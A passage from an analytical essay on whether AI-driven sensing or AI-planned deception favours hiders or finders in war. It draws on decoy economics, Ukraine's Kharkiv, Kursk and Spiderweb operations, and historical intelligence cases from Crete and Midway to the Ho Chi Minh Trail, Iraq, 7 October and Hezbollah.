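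AI lets the hider manufacture evidence that exploits those assumptions. In 2019, Geist and Blumenthal had in mind generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces fakes, another tries to detect them, and each improves in response to the other. People know the technique for its photographs of imaginary faces, but it could also produce the radar or radio signature of an imaginary missile battery. Software that detects fakes needs genuine examples for comparison, so the hider can make detection harder by mixing false signals into its real traffic.

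Geist and Blumenthal call an automated system that plans deception a "fog-of-war machine." It can work by confusing the enemy, without making them believe a particular lie. Geist and Blumenthal give the example of a computer-generated picture that looks like a furnished room at first glance but contains no object anyone can name. An army might try to arrange decoys, radio traffic and real equipment so that the whole battlefield is similarly hard for the enemy's analysts and software to interpret.

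Ryan and Singer call this kind of deception A-type, because it increases ambiguity. M-type deception makes the enemy certain of something false. A 1981 CIA research project recommended M-type deception where possible. A confused commander may wait, keep reserves everywhere or fire at every suspected position, while a commander who is certain of the wrong thing sends his reserves to the wrong place. But M-type deception depends on knowing what the enemy commander already believes, and AI seems better suited to causing confusion on a large scale.

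Armies rely on deception less than one would expect if it is so useful. Geist and Blumenthal say this is because planners have usually improvised it, and because commanders hesitate to commit troops to a ruse when they could use them to attack. A ruse that the enemy sees through is also worse than no ruse at all. Geist and Blumenthal think AI could make planning for deception systematic.

Their argument is weaker on what the hider knows about the finder. An army can't learn from good data on its own tanks which features the enemy's software relies on or whether last week's decoys fooled anyone. The attackers who beat the Go program KataGo could practise against a copy of it, but a hider may have to test its fakes on its own sensors and hope the enemy's are similar. The CIA project listed accurate feedback among its maxims of deception for this reason. The hider can also stop being the only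 side that knows which targets are real if a spy or hacker steals its list of decoys.

### Does more data make the search harder?

Geist's book *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023) develops the argument, focusing mainly on mobile missiles and submarines. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), a review by Lin, a Stanford specialist in security and technology, identifies two reasons why more sensor data does not necessarily lift the fog of war.

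First, the data may be unreliable, so the finder needs some theory of which data to ignore. Suppose three sources place a brigade in a forest and a fourth places it in a town. The forest is more likely if the sources are independent and honest, but the brigade may well be in the town if the enemy controls the first three. The finder can't tell from the four reports alone which is the case. A fifth report would help only if the finder had some reason to trust it.

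The second reason comes from the theory of computation. Suppose a drone films ten similar trucks in the morning and ten in the afternoon. There are 3,628,800 ways to match the morning trucks to the afternoon ones. A third sighting raises the number of possible histories to about 13 trillion. Adding ten decoys would raise the number for just two sightings to more than two quintillion. For two sightings, fast methods always find the best match without checking every combination. For three or more, the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly.

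Lin notes that this result is for the worst case. The problem may be much easier on an ordinary battlefield, because most of the 13 trillion histories are impossible. For example, a truck cannot travel 300 kilometres in an hour. Approximate methods can also find a good answer in far less time than it would take to find the best one. But these methods depend on assumptions about the problem, and a hider can try to create situations where those assumptions fail.

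The complexity argument also applies to the hider. Choosing where to put each decoy and when to switch on each false radio is a hard optimisation problem, so both sides have to settle for a good enough answer. The argument about unreliable data is stronger, because if a real launcher and a decoy produce identical readings on every sensor the finder has, no amount of computing can tell them apart. Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, describes a broader version that Geist calls "engineered multistability", in which the hider ensures that each sensor reading fits several contradictory explanations.

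*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND study published in January 2026, also suggests that hiders are more likely to have the advantage. It urges the American military to use AI for deception, among other purposes. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the study describes hypothetical software that directs swarms of decoys, generates false radio traffic, moves troops while no satellite is overhead, and sometimes deliberately reveals real units to add confusion. The study's reasons are largely the same as Geist's: combining sensor data is NP-hard, and even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it does not have.

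The agreement carries less weight because Geist is one of the study's seven authors. The study is also, by its own description, a preliminary assessment, and it makes a conceptual argument rather than testing one system against another. It assumes a hider that has robots to spare and knows when satellites will pass, which fits a major power such as China. A poorer opponent would have to rely on older methods, such as tunnels and civilian clothes.

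### What hiding costs

Each way of hiding takes something away from the force that uses it.

| Means | What the finder loses | What the hider pays |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersal | A target worth a large strike | Fewer troops at any one point, and longer supply rounds |
| Frequent movement | A location that is still correct when the strike arrives | Fuel, wear, and time that it could have spent firing |
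| Radio silence | Signals to trace | Slow orders, and no live data from its own sensors |
| Tunnels | The view from above | Long digging, and entrances that the enemy can watch |
| Decoys | Confidence that a target is real | Money, and crews to place and move them |
| Jamming | The link between a drone and its pilot | A strong signal that reveals the jammer and can disrupt friendly radios |
| Poisoned data | Trust in its own records and models | The effort of getting at the data, with little way to tell whether it worked |

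Decoys can save an army more than they cost if the attacker cannot tell them from real weapons. Suppose an army has 20 launchers and 80 decoys, each costing a twentieth as much as a launcher. The attacker has 30 missiles, and each destroys its target. Without decoys, the army would lose all 20 launchers. With indistinguishable decoys, it would lose only six on average. The decoys cost as much as four launchers and save an average of 14.

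Now suppose the attacker adds a heat sensor that exposes 60 of the decoys, because their makers copied only the shape. The 30 missiles then destroy 15 launchers, and the decoys save only one launcher more than they cost. If the attacker has 100 missiles, it can fire at everything, and the decoys save no launchers, although they use up 80 missiles. The value of a decoy therefore depends on the enemy's sensors and its stock of ammunition. Ryan and Singer report that Russia sends dozens of decoy drones almost every night to overwhelm Ukraine's air defenders and confuse them about which targets are real.

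Methods of hiding also become obsolete. Pixel-locking software got Ukrainian drones past Russian jamming. More expensive weapons have used the technique since the 1970s, Grossman and Goldman note in their article for NDU Press (2026). Russian jamming lost much of its value once the technique reached mass-produced drones.

Chinese troops are training to attack an opponent's AI software as well as its sensors. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that the People's Liberation Army calls this "counter-AI warfare". Soldiers learn to alter how a vehicle looks to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that software misidentifies it. They also learn to feed false data into an opponent's systems and to swamp them with noise. Commanders practise noticing when their own machines are wrong, which suggests that they expect opponents to use the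 same methods. Ryan and Singer add that Chinese doctrine makes commanders draw up deception plans personally, whereas Western armies tend to leave them to specialist staff. This evidence shows what the Chinese military is preparing for, but how well these methods would work against American systems is unknown, and each side has good reason to keep its test results secret.

Deception can harm civilians. If false signals persuade an army that a headquarters is in an apartment block, it may bomb the block. In *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Corn (2026), a former chief lawyer of US Cyber Command, asks who would be responsible under the law of war. A party that seizes control of an enemy's weapon and directs it at civilians is responsible for the result. Corn thinks it is much harder to treat misleading the enemy as controlling its weapons,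 and he warns that treating it that way might excuse the deceived side from checking its targets. The problem is older than AI. On D-Day the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German troops away from the beaches.

### The front line in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best test of these arguments so far, because both armies have many drones and, according to the Hoover Institution, use AI to help locate and identify targets.

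In May 2022, early in the war in Ukraine, a Russian battalion tried to cross the Donets River on floating bridges. A Ukrainian drone had already identified the site, and artillery fired on the troops as they bunched up on both banks. According to Garnier and Néron-Bancel, Russia lost more than 70 armoured vehicles and almost 500 soldiers. A river crossing is close to ideal for the side trying to find its enemy, because the crossing force has to gather in one place and cannot leave quickly.

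Moving near the front then became more dangerous. By spring 2024, when Garnier and Néron-Bancel wrote, armoured vehicles could not drive along the front line in daylight. Small explosive drones, which pilots steered using the drone's camera, could find soldiers in their trenches. Areas further back became dangerous too. In October 2023, Ukrainian missiles destroyed nine Russian helicopters on two airfields far behind the line. But a senior French officer told the two researchers that valid targets are harder to identify further from the front.

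One response was to send machines into the area the enemy could see. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines that played recordings of soldiers' voices. Dozens of robotic ground vehicles then cleared mines and fired machine guns at a trench while armed drones flew overhead. Ryan and Singer report that Ukraine took the trench without any of its soldiers crossing the line. While the loudspeakers were an old-fashioned trick, the robots were a different kind of adaptation, because a force that can tolerate losing its vehicles has less need to hide them.

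### Kharkiv, Kursk and Spiderweb

Ukraine also achieved surprise on a much larger scale. In August 2022 it gathered five armoured and mechanised brigades for an offensive in the Kharkiv region without Russian intelligence noticing. Ukraine had spent the summer announcing an attack on Kherson, at the other end of the front, and Russia had moved troops there. The Kharkiv attack in September broke through a thinly held line and recovered a large area within days.

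Two years later, in August 2024, Ukrainian troops invaded the Russian region of Kursk. Ryan and Singer explain that Ukraine had encouraged both Russia and its own allies to keep believing that it could no longer mount a large offensive. This follows Magruder's principle, one of the CIA's maxims, that it is easier to keep an opponent in a belief than to change it. Images of brigades near a border do not show whether the brigades are there to defend it or cross it, so an analyst who has ruled out an attack can see the images and still be surprised.

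In June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with small drones hidden in tractor-trailers. Singer's *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready* (2025) puts the loss at a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft. The trucks drove on public roads, where cameras could record them, but they looked like all the other trucks. Finding them posed the same base-rate problem as finding missile launchers, with far more innocent vehicles to search. The same month, the United States used deception to conceal when and where its B-2 bombers would strike Iran's nuclear sites, according to Small Wars Journal's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025).

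These cases refute the claim that there is nowhere to hide, but not the claim that drones make the front itself visible, because none of the three operations depended on gathering a large force unseen under the enemy's drones. At Kharkiv, Ukraine attacked where Russia was not looking closely, and in 2022 both sides had far fewer drones than they had later. At Kursk it hid its intention, and in Spiderweb it hid among civilians. Garnier and Néron-Bancel conclude that transparency is always limited in space and time, and that an army has to win and defend it, much as an air force does with control of the air. They also argue that technology currently favours the finder in locating objects, but the hider in concealing what those objects are for.

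The three surprises are a poor guide to how often surprise succeeds. They are well known because they worked, and nobody outside the two armies has a list of the attacks that drones exposed in advance or that commanders cancelled for fear of exposure. The US Army's tactics manual, which Ryan and Singer quote, claims that deception is "almost always worth the costs", but the historical cases behind that claim may also be biased towards successes.

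Surprise was not decisive either, so a side that fools a better-informed adversary cannot count on winning. Russia had retaken most of the ground in Kursk by the spring of 2025, and it continued to bomb Ukraine after losing the aircraft.

Generative AI may be changing the balance between hiding and finding again. In July 2026 Corn said it was already being used to imitate voices and messages and to create false radar, heat and sound signatures. He does not name a battle in which the false signatures misled an army's software. If the price of a convincing signature falls as the price of drones did, an army searching for targets could face thousands of false vehicles instead of a few dozen. But a false signal that reaches one sensor still has to match what all the others detect, and a drone flown over the supposed tank will show that nothing is there.

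### When hiding keeps a force from fighting

An army can avoid destruction and still lose most of its usefulness. Suppose an artillery battery could fire continuously if nobody were looking for it. Because the enemy can locate its guns, it fires for five minutes, then spends 25 minutes driving to a new position and setting up. It now fires for ten minutes in each hour, so the enemy has cut its fire by five sixths without hitting a gun. This might happen even if the enemy's sensors found the battery only occasionally, as long as the crew believed that staying put was too dangerous.

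Garnier and Néron-Bancel describe commanders as torn between the need for constant data and the need for radio silence. A headquarters that switches off its transmitters is harder to find, but it can no longer run the fast, connected kill chain that was supposed to give its side the advantage. Units that scatter are safer until they have to attack. They must then either gather in view of the enemy or fight in small groups.

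Armies have faced this trade-off before. Until the late eighteenth century an army marched as a single body, and enemy cavalry could easily find it. France then divided its armies into corps that marched separately and came together for battle. An enemy that located one corps could not tell where the main attack would come, or whether the corps was isolated or bait. Dispersal worked for Napoleon because his corps could reunite before the enemy responded effectively, but drones and long-range weapons now make reuniting the dangerous moment.

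Garnier and Néron-Bancel suggest creating "corridors of opacity" for that moment. An attacker would jam or destroy the enemy's sensors in one area for a limited time, then move through it quickly and in large numbers. To do this, the attacker would need good information about the enemy's sensors, so hiding an attack also depends on being good at finding. It would also use up jammers and weapons that the attacker could use only once or twice before the enemy adjusted.

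Searching for the enemy can therefore help a side even when it fails to locate its targets, as long as the enemy believes that side can find its forces and has the weapons to hit them. A side gains less from this if its own forces also have to hide. In Ukraine each army imposed the same restrictions on the other, which helps explain why the front moved so little for so long.

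## Did the better-informed side win past wars?

The war in Ukraine is a poor test of how much a large information advantage helps, because both armies can see a great deal of each other. In several earlier wars, one side knew far more than the other. This section compares those wars by what the better-informed side knew, what it could do with that knowledge, how its opponent adapted, and what followed.

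### Crete, 1941

In late April 1941 the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, who had broken the German air force's radio code, warned Churchill that Germany planned to take Crete from the air. Such decrypts were called Ultra. The blog post *Enigma decrypts and the Battle of Crete* (2016) reproduces part of one that reached General Bernard Freyberg, the commander on the island, on 6 May. It listed the places the Germans meant to seize, including the airfield at Maleme, and the air landings and sea transports that would follow. According to NZHistory, the British lacked only the date of the invasion and the relative strengths of the German sea and airborne forces.

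The Germans knew almost nothing about the defenders of Crete. Richter (2013) writes in *Operation Mercury, the Invasion of Crete* that few operations in history had begun in "such absolute ignorance". The defenders also had more men on the island as a whole. The Germans landed on 20 May and held the whole island by 1 June.

Historians disagree about why Freyberg did not make better use of the warning. Richter, following the historian Antony Beevor, writes that Freyberg's superiors told him the information came from an agent, so he didn't fully trust it. He also remembered the 1915 Gallipoli landings, expected the main attack to come by sea, and kept many of his troops on the coast. EBSCO's *Battle of Crete (World War II)* instead attributes his response to orders not to reinforce key positions, in case the Germans guessed how the British knew about them. In both accounts, the effort to protect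 the source made the information less useful.

At three of the four landing areas the defenders contained the parachutists. At Maleme, Freyberg had left the heights west of the airfield empty, and more than a battalion of parachutists landed there without losses. The New Zealand colonel holding the hill above the airfield waited for reinforcements that didn't come, and withdrew during the first night. Communications were poor, and some battalions had only one radio. The runway was intact because the Royal Air Force, hoping to use it again, had opposed blowing it up. German mountain troops began landing on it the next day. Richter thinks that even one heavy machine gun on the hill might have stopped them.

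He also blames German control of the air and a British command system in which officers waited for orders. Ultra could not supply fighter aircraft or radios, so the fourth premise, that the informed side has the means to act, was only partly true. But Richter's account suggests that the defenders came close to winning. Troops on one more ridge might have been enough, and without the decrypts the defence would have been weaker from the start. German losses were so heavy that Hitler never again attempted an airborne assault on that scale.

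### Midway and the Atlantic

A year later American codebreakers gave Admiral Chester Nimitz a similar warning, and he had the means to use it. In the spring of 1942 they could read parts of the main Japanese naval code, and they learned that Japan would soon attack a place it called "AF", which they suspected was Midway. To check, they arranged for the island's garrison to radio, without encryption, that its water plant had broken down. A Japanese message soon mentioned that AF was short of water.

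Nimitz had three aircraft carriers. The Japanese fleet was much larger, but Admiral Yamamoto had spread it across the Pacific in a plan that depended on surprise, and only four of his carriers were near Midway. Nimitz could therefore fight part of the enemy's force with nearly all of his own, which is the advantage Lanchester's square law predicts for a side that fights a divided enemy. American dive-bombers fatally damaged all four carriers on 4 June, and the United States lost one of its own in the battle.

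Codebreaking allowed Nimitz to send his carriers to the right place at Midway, but it did not win the battle itself. Japan had changed its codebooks in late May, too late to hide its plan. The American torpedo bombers attacked first and lost most of their aircraft without scoring a hit. One group of dive-bombers, running low on fuel, found the Japanese carriers only because its leader followed a lone destroyer. The battle ended Japan's run of conquests in the central Pacific, but the war lasted three more years, and the United States would have built many more carriers than Japan in any case.

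In the Battle of the Atlantic, both sides read each other's messages. From the middle of 1941, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park could read German submarine signals quickly enough for the British to steer convoys around waiting U-boats. In February 1942, the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic boats, and the codebreakers could not read their messages for about ten months. During this time, German codebreakers were reading an Allied convoy cipher, and they continued to do so until the middle of 1943.

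The Allies lost more shipping in 1942 than in any other year. The loss of Ultra is one reason, but Germany also had more submarines by then, and the United States was slow to organise convoys along its coast. Bletchley had regained access by March 1943, but U-boats still sank a great many ships that month. In May, the Allies sank about 40 submarines, and Germany withdrew most of the rest from the North Atlantic. By then the Allies had more escorts, small aircraft carriers, long-range aircraft that covered the middle of the ocean, and a radar that U-boats could not detect.

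Estimates of Ultra's contribution to this victory vary widely. The German naval historian Jürgen Rohwer credited the rerouting of convoys in late 1941 with saving more than a million tons of shipping, and thought that without Ultra the turning point would have come months later. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later wrote the official history of British intelligence, believed that Ultra shortened the whole war by at least two years. The naval historian W. J. R. Gardner thought that other writers had exaggerated Ultra's role in the Atlantic. Hinsley's figure is the hardest to defend, because it depends on guesses about how long the U-boats would have delayed the invasion of France and what the Allies would have done instead, including whether the United States, which had atomic bombs by August 1945, would have used them on Germany.

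The Battle of the Atlantic shows that information can replace a lot of force when the aim is to avoid a fight. A convoy that knew where the submarines were could sail around them without extra escorts, but destroying the submarines took ships and aircraft as well as information.

### Sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

Between 1968 and 1972, the US Air Force tried to use sensors and computers to monitor the entire Ho Chi Minh Trail, a web of jungle roads through Laos that North Vietnam used to send troops and supplies to the war in South Vietnam. Under a programme called Igloo White, aircraft dropped about 20,000 sensors along the trail, most of which detected sound or ground vibrations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) explains that circling aircraft relayed the signals to two IBM computers in Thailand. Analysts there worked out where a convoy was heading, and strike aircraft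 could sometimes reach it in five minutes.

According to Nalty's *The War against Trucks* (2005), an official Air Force history, the equipment cost $1.68 billion. Guided bombs and changes to aircraft added $450 million, and running the system cost about $200 million a year. Nalty also writes that operations cost at least another $2 billion in total, which is hard to reconcile with the annual figure. In GAO's *Cost and Effectiveness of Electronic Sensor and Surveillance Systems*, congressional auditors counted $1.4 billion for fiscal years 1967 to 1970, including sensors used elsewhere in the region. They concluded that nobody could objectively evaluate what the money had achieved.

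The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks in four dry seasons, more than 19,000 of them in 1970–71. But North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970, so the claims for 1970–71 alone exceeded three years of imports. They were also far higher than the American embassy's estimate of how many trucks North Vietnam had. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted the pilots' claims by 75 percent, which would reduce the total to 11,500.

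That discount was arbitrary too. Crews could repair damaged trucks, so the same truck may have been counted more than once. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later found a rough match between the number of trucks North Vietnam imported and the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos, although he did not think this proved the claims. The claims were hard to verify because aircraft often bombed a zone in the dark, and the airmen saw explosions but no wrecks. General Alton Slay, who ran operations for the air force in charge of the campaign, doubted that anyone could prove the sensor-guided night strikes had "killed a single truck".

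The North Vietnamese adapted to American surveillance and bombing in many ways. They hid the roads under trellises of branches and potted plants, and built one or two miles of new road a day. They hung buckets of urine in trees to fool the chemical sensors and drove animals past other sensors. Their gunners shot down more than 150 aircraft in four dry seasons. They sent convoys through in the gap between the American day and night patrols. When aircraft attacked, drivers abandoned their trucks, which the Soviet Union and China could replace more easily than North Vietnam could replace drivers who knew the roads.

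In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and artillery. Colonel Sheridan Moran, an Air Force intelligence officer, told Congress that the sensors had detected the unusual traffic and that "We knew all the time what was coming down". But he conceded that counting convoys had not revealed the switch from small infiltrations to a full invasion. C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst, added that the sensors covered only the roads the Americans had already found.

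Even perfect coverage might not have been enough. The Pentagon analyst Thomas Thayer estimated that only about a twentieth of North Vietnam's imports went down the trail and that more than two thirds of this reached the battlefield. On those figures, North Vietnam lost less than 2 percent of its imports to the campaign. Nalty explains that North Vietnam could also avoid battle when supplies ran low, because it could choose when to fight. He thinks bombing supply lines could work only if ground forces made the enemy use up supplies at the same time. North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975.

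The same kind of sensor worked well at Khe Sanh, an American base that North Vietnamese troops besieged in 1968. Even the Marines there praised the sensor project, which their service had opposed. The enemy had to approach a known place, within range of the defenders' guns.

### Iraq in 2007

Four decades later, American intelligence could track individuals by their phones. The NSA's Real Time Regional Gateway got this intelligence to soldiers in Iraq much faster than before. Part of the earlier delay arose because soldiers had to connect to databases in Washington to get signals that had been collected in Iraq, according to an internal NSA article published by The Intercept.

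General David Petraeus, who commanded the coalition forces, gave this kind of tracking much of the credit for the fall in violence. He said it had directly enabled "the removal of almost 4,000 insurgents", according to a passage from Shane Harris's history of cyberwar quoted in emptywheel's *If the NSA “Won” the War in Iraq* (2014). Much of the public praise for the Gateway comes from people who used or built it, such as the NSA leaders who described it in Fox News' *Inside the NSA's Real Time Regional Gateway*.

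Violence fell steeply between mid-2007 and the end of 2008, but much else changed in those months. President Bush sent five more brigades in the "surge". Sunni tribes that had fought the Americans turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq, and the United States paid many of their men. The Shia leader Muqtada al-Sadr ordered his militia to stop fighting. In Baghdad, Sunnis and Shias had already driven each other out of many mixed districts, which left fewer people to attack. *Iraq War, Surge*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Citizendium, mentions critics who thought the payments mattered more than Petraeus's methods. In 2012, the political scientists Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro compared different parts of Iraq and concluded that reducing the violence had required both the extra troops and the tribal alliances. Their comparison did not isolate the effect of the NSA's tracking.

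An earlier success suggests that tracking was not enough by itself. In 2005 an NSA tool called Quadra Spectre matched text messages to locations in northern Iraq. An internal account, *Success Against al-Zarqawi’s Group in Northern Iraq* (The Intercept, 2018), credits the tool with helping to kill or capture 134 high-level insurgents in 90 days. Violence in Iraq still grew much worse in 2006. This is weak evidence, because the tool covered one region and the later effort was far larger. But it fits the view that tracking worked in 2007 because there were more troops to make raids and hold neighbourhoods afterwards.

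It may be impossible to say how much each cause contributed. Former insurgents who changed sides could identify neighbours who still belonged to al-Qaeda, so the alliances were also a source of intelligence. Kress made the same point about soldiers in his models of insurgency.

The gains did not last. American troops left in 2011, and by 2014 Islamic State, a successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq, held large parts of the country. The emptywheel post treats this as evidence against the NSA's claim of victory. The tracking may still have worked in 2007, but killing or capturing 4,000 insurgents did not settle who would govern the Sunni areas.

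### What Israel knew before 7 October

On the morning of 7 October 2023, about 5,500 attackers led by Hamas crossed from Gaza into Israel through 114 breaches in the border fence, according to army findings reported by JNS. They killed more than 1,200 people and kidnapped 251 (Jewish Insider, *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy*, 2025). Israel watched Gaza with cameras, drones and sensors and listened to phone calls there. A senior officer who presented the army's inquiry to reporters called the day "a complete failure" (Eglash, 2025).

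Israel had Hamas's attack plan. ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, named after the army's term for the plan, reports that Israeli intelligence first uncovered an outline in 2018 and brought it to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's attention. In May 2022, Military Intelligence obtained a detailed version, which described a surprise assault to overrun the Gaza Division, the force guarding the border, and attack Israeli territory.

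But the collection had large gaps. According to DW, captured documents and interrogations showed that Hamas had considered using the plan in May 2021, when Israeli military intelligence did not know about it. Hamas also came close to attacking in the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023, which Israel learned only during the war. If Hamas had attacked in April 2022, the Israeli army would not yet have had the detailed plan.

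An inquiry by the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, found that Hamas phones began using 45 Israeli SIM cards, one after another, between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack (summarised in Michigan Public, 2025). At 3:03 a.m. on the day of the attack, the Shin Bet warned other agencies that this could point to an offensive, but its officers discounted the sign because a similar number of cards had come into use at the same time the year before. The head of the service briefed his deputies at 4:30 a.m., and a team went south, but it was too small to stop an invasion.

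### Why officers discounted the plan

A review committee concluded that the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence, according to findings published by Israel National News. Competent analysis of the intelligence the army already had could have prompted an alert and a significant response.

Most senior officers who discussed the Jericho Wall plan thought it described a force Hamas hoped to build one day. They believed Hamas was deterred and wanted a long-term arrangement with Israel. Southern Command's most extreme scenario for an attack without warning had several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points, so a plan as large as Jericho Wall looked unrealistic. The real attack had about 14 times as many breaches as that scenario's maximum of eight.

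The army was also focused on other threats. The General Staff considered Hamas's roughly 15,000 rockets the main threat from Gaza and assigned most of its Gaza intelligence resources to them. Dawn (2025) reports that the military's investigation found the army had concentrated on other fronts, such as Hezbollah in Lebanon, and relied too heavily on intelligence and barriers to protect the border. This made advance warning of an attack more important, because few troops were at the border to cope if no warning came.

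Information did not reach the people who needed it either. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, said he first heard of Jericho Wall after the attack, although he had previously headed both Military Intelligence and Southern Command. Some officers who read the 2022 version did not know about the 2018 one, so they could not see that Hamas had been developing the idea for years. The Operations Directorate discussed the plan twice in 2022. A Southern Command document from that November had one page, out of about 60, on a large above-ground assault, described there as a "raid".

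Two or three junior analysts disagreed. One of them, known as "V", was a sergeant in the signals-intelligence Unit 8200. In an e-mail quoted by IDA, an American defence research institute, V wrote that Hamas had practised the plan and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper".

AI might have prevented some of these failures. Software that searched old files could have connected the two versions of the plan, and a language model could have compared V's reports of Hamas exercises with the document. But senior officers had already read the plan, and faster analysis would have helped only if it changed their view of Hamas.

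Roberta Wohlstetter gave the classic explanation of such surprises in *Pearl Harbor* (1962). She distinguished signals, which point to the enemy's real intention, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading information around them. The United States had many signals before the Japanese attack in 1941, but they were easy to pick out only afterwards. The SIM cards fit her theory well, since the same sign had appeared a year earlier without an attack. The plan fits less well, because it explicitly described what Hamas later did, and officers noticed it but misread what it meant.

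Richard Betts came closer to explaining this in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He argued that intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous and people have to interpret it using what they already believe. He thought the worst mistakes usually came from the leaders who received the intelligence, less often from analysts, and seldom from the people who collected it. He also doubted that reforms would help much. For example, if an organisation appoints someone to argue against the prevailing view, colleagues soon learn to ignore that person because disagreeing is their job.

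Israel had tried that reform. After Egypt and Syria surprised it in 1973, Military Intelligence set up a unit to challenge accepted assessments. In the weeks before the 2023 attack, the army created "red teams" to question its assumptions about Hamas. They reported at the end of September and largely agreed that the Hamas leader, Yahya Sinwar, was not seeking escalation. The Center for Israel Education (2025) notes that three of the main failings of 2023, including missed warning signs, had also appeared in the inquiry into the 1973 war. Betts's ranking of mistakes fits this case less well, because most of the intelligence officers shared their commanders' view.

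A correct warning may also look wrong afterwards. If an analyst had predicted an attack in April 2023, the warning would have looked like a false alarm, even though Hamas nearly attacked then. In the Butler Review's terms, Hamas's plan was a secret that Israel discovered, but the date was a mystery until Hamas chose it.

But the army did not need to know the date to reinforce the border. Suppose only one in ten alerts like the one on the last night came before a real attack. Sending several battalions to the border on all ten nights would still have harmed Israel far less than leaving the border thinly defended on the night of the attack. Betts's argument therefore supports keeping enough force in place to survive a mistake. The inquiries may not settle who was responsible for failing to do so, because the panel examining how the army handled the plan had no mandate to examine political leaders.

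### Hezbollah in 2024

Less than a year later, the same army used good intelligence to do heavy damage to Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group backed by Iran. Hezbollah had been firing into northern Israel since 8 October 2023 in support of Hamas. Israel had been studying the group since the 2006 war, when Israeli troops could not find most of its positions.

Hezbollah knew that Israel was tracking its phones. In February 2024 its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, told fighters to get rid of them, and the group relied more on pagers. Israeli intelligence had anticipated this and sold Hezbollah pagers with explosives inside. On 17 September thousands of them exploded, and booby-trapped radios exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people and wounded thousands, including civilians. On 20 September an air strike killed senior commanders of Hezbollah's best troops at a meeting in Beirut.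 A week later Israel killed Nasrallah in his underground headquarters. It also bombed many rocket stores and launchers, and its troops entered southern Lebanon on 1 October.

All six premises came close to holding. Israel knew where the leaders and weapons were and had the aircraft to hit them. Hezbollah adapted by giving up its phones, but Israel had already sabotaged the replacement devices. Hezbollah then lost its communications and most of its senior commanders within two weeks, which left little time to adapt again. It had promised to keep firing until the war in Gaza stopped, but on 27 November it accepted a ceasefire while that war continued.

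This was a decisive advantage for a limited aim, and Israel could use the pager attack only once, because Hezbollah will not trust pagers again. The group also survived. Its supply route through Syria became much harder to use when the Assad government fell in December 2024, and in August 2025 the Lebanese government ordered its army to prepare a plan to disarm the group. At the end of 2025, Hezbollah still refused to give up all its weapons, while Israel held several positions inside Lebanon and continued its air strikes.

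In Gaza, Israel had long lists of targets but far more trouble using them to reach a settlement. It aimed to destroy Hamas as an army and a government and to recover the hostages. It killed Sinwar and most of the other leaders who had planned the attack, and the war killed tens of thousands of Palestinians. Yet when a ceasefire took effect in October 2025, Hamas still had armed men, and it soon reasserted control over the part of Gaza that Israeli troops did not occupy. It returned the last living hostages under the ceasefire agreement. Hamas's tunnels, hostages and supply of new recruits made it hard to defeat. Israel was also trying to end Hamas as a power in Gaza, a much more ambitious aim than getting Hezbollah to stop firing and withdraw from the border.

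### Is intelligence secondary to force?

Two historians have argued that writers on intelligence exaggerate its importance. David Kahn, in *An Historical Theory of Intelligence* (2001), held that it is a secondary factor in war because it can only help a commander make better use of the strength he has. He also thought that defenders need it more than attackers do, because an attacker chooses the time and place and can succeed without knowing much, while a defender has to find out where the attack will come. John Keegan, in *Intelligence in War* (2003), concluded from cases including Crete and Midway that fighting decides wars and that foreknowledge does not protect against disaster.

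| Case | Could the informed side act on its knowledge? | Did the opponent adapt in time? | Result for the informed side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crete, 1941 | Partly | Yes, by sending its reserves to Maleme | Lost the island |
| Midway, 1942 | Yes | No | Won the battle |
| Atlantic, 1941–43 | At first only by avoiding submarines | Yes, for ten months | Won, with many more ships and aircraft |
| Ho Chi Minh Trail, 1968–72 | Yes, but seldom accurately | Yes | Failed to stop the supplies |
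| Iraq, 2007–08 | Yes, with extra troops and allies | Not until the Americans left | Violence fell for some years |
| Gaza border, 2023 | Yes, but left few troops there | It had no need to | Suffered a disaster |
| Lebanon, 2024 | Yes | No | Obtained a ceasefire |

Crete supports both historians. The defenders knew the plan and still lost to attackers who knew almost nothing, as Kahn's view of attack and defence would lead one to expect. Midway also fits Kahn's view, since Nimitz was defending and could not have guarded every island. Lebanon is harder to reconcile with it, because the attacker depended on intelligence throughout. Without that intelligence, its air force would not have known which buildings to hit and could not have produced the same result so quickly. Kahn's rule may apply better to armies that attack to take ground than to campaigns aimed at particular people.

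Keegan's emphasis on force does not explain the American failure on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. The Americans had overwhelming air power and a great deal of data, but they failed because North Vietnam could hide, replace what it lost and wait. In October 2023, Israel had a far stronger army than Hamas but had posted too little of it on the border. In both cases the informed side was strong enough overall but could not apply its strength in the right place at the right time.

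### The trouble with famous cases

Historians did not choose these battles at random. Crete and 7 October are famous partly because the better-informed side surprisingly lost, and Midway is famous because the smaller fleet won.

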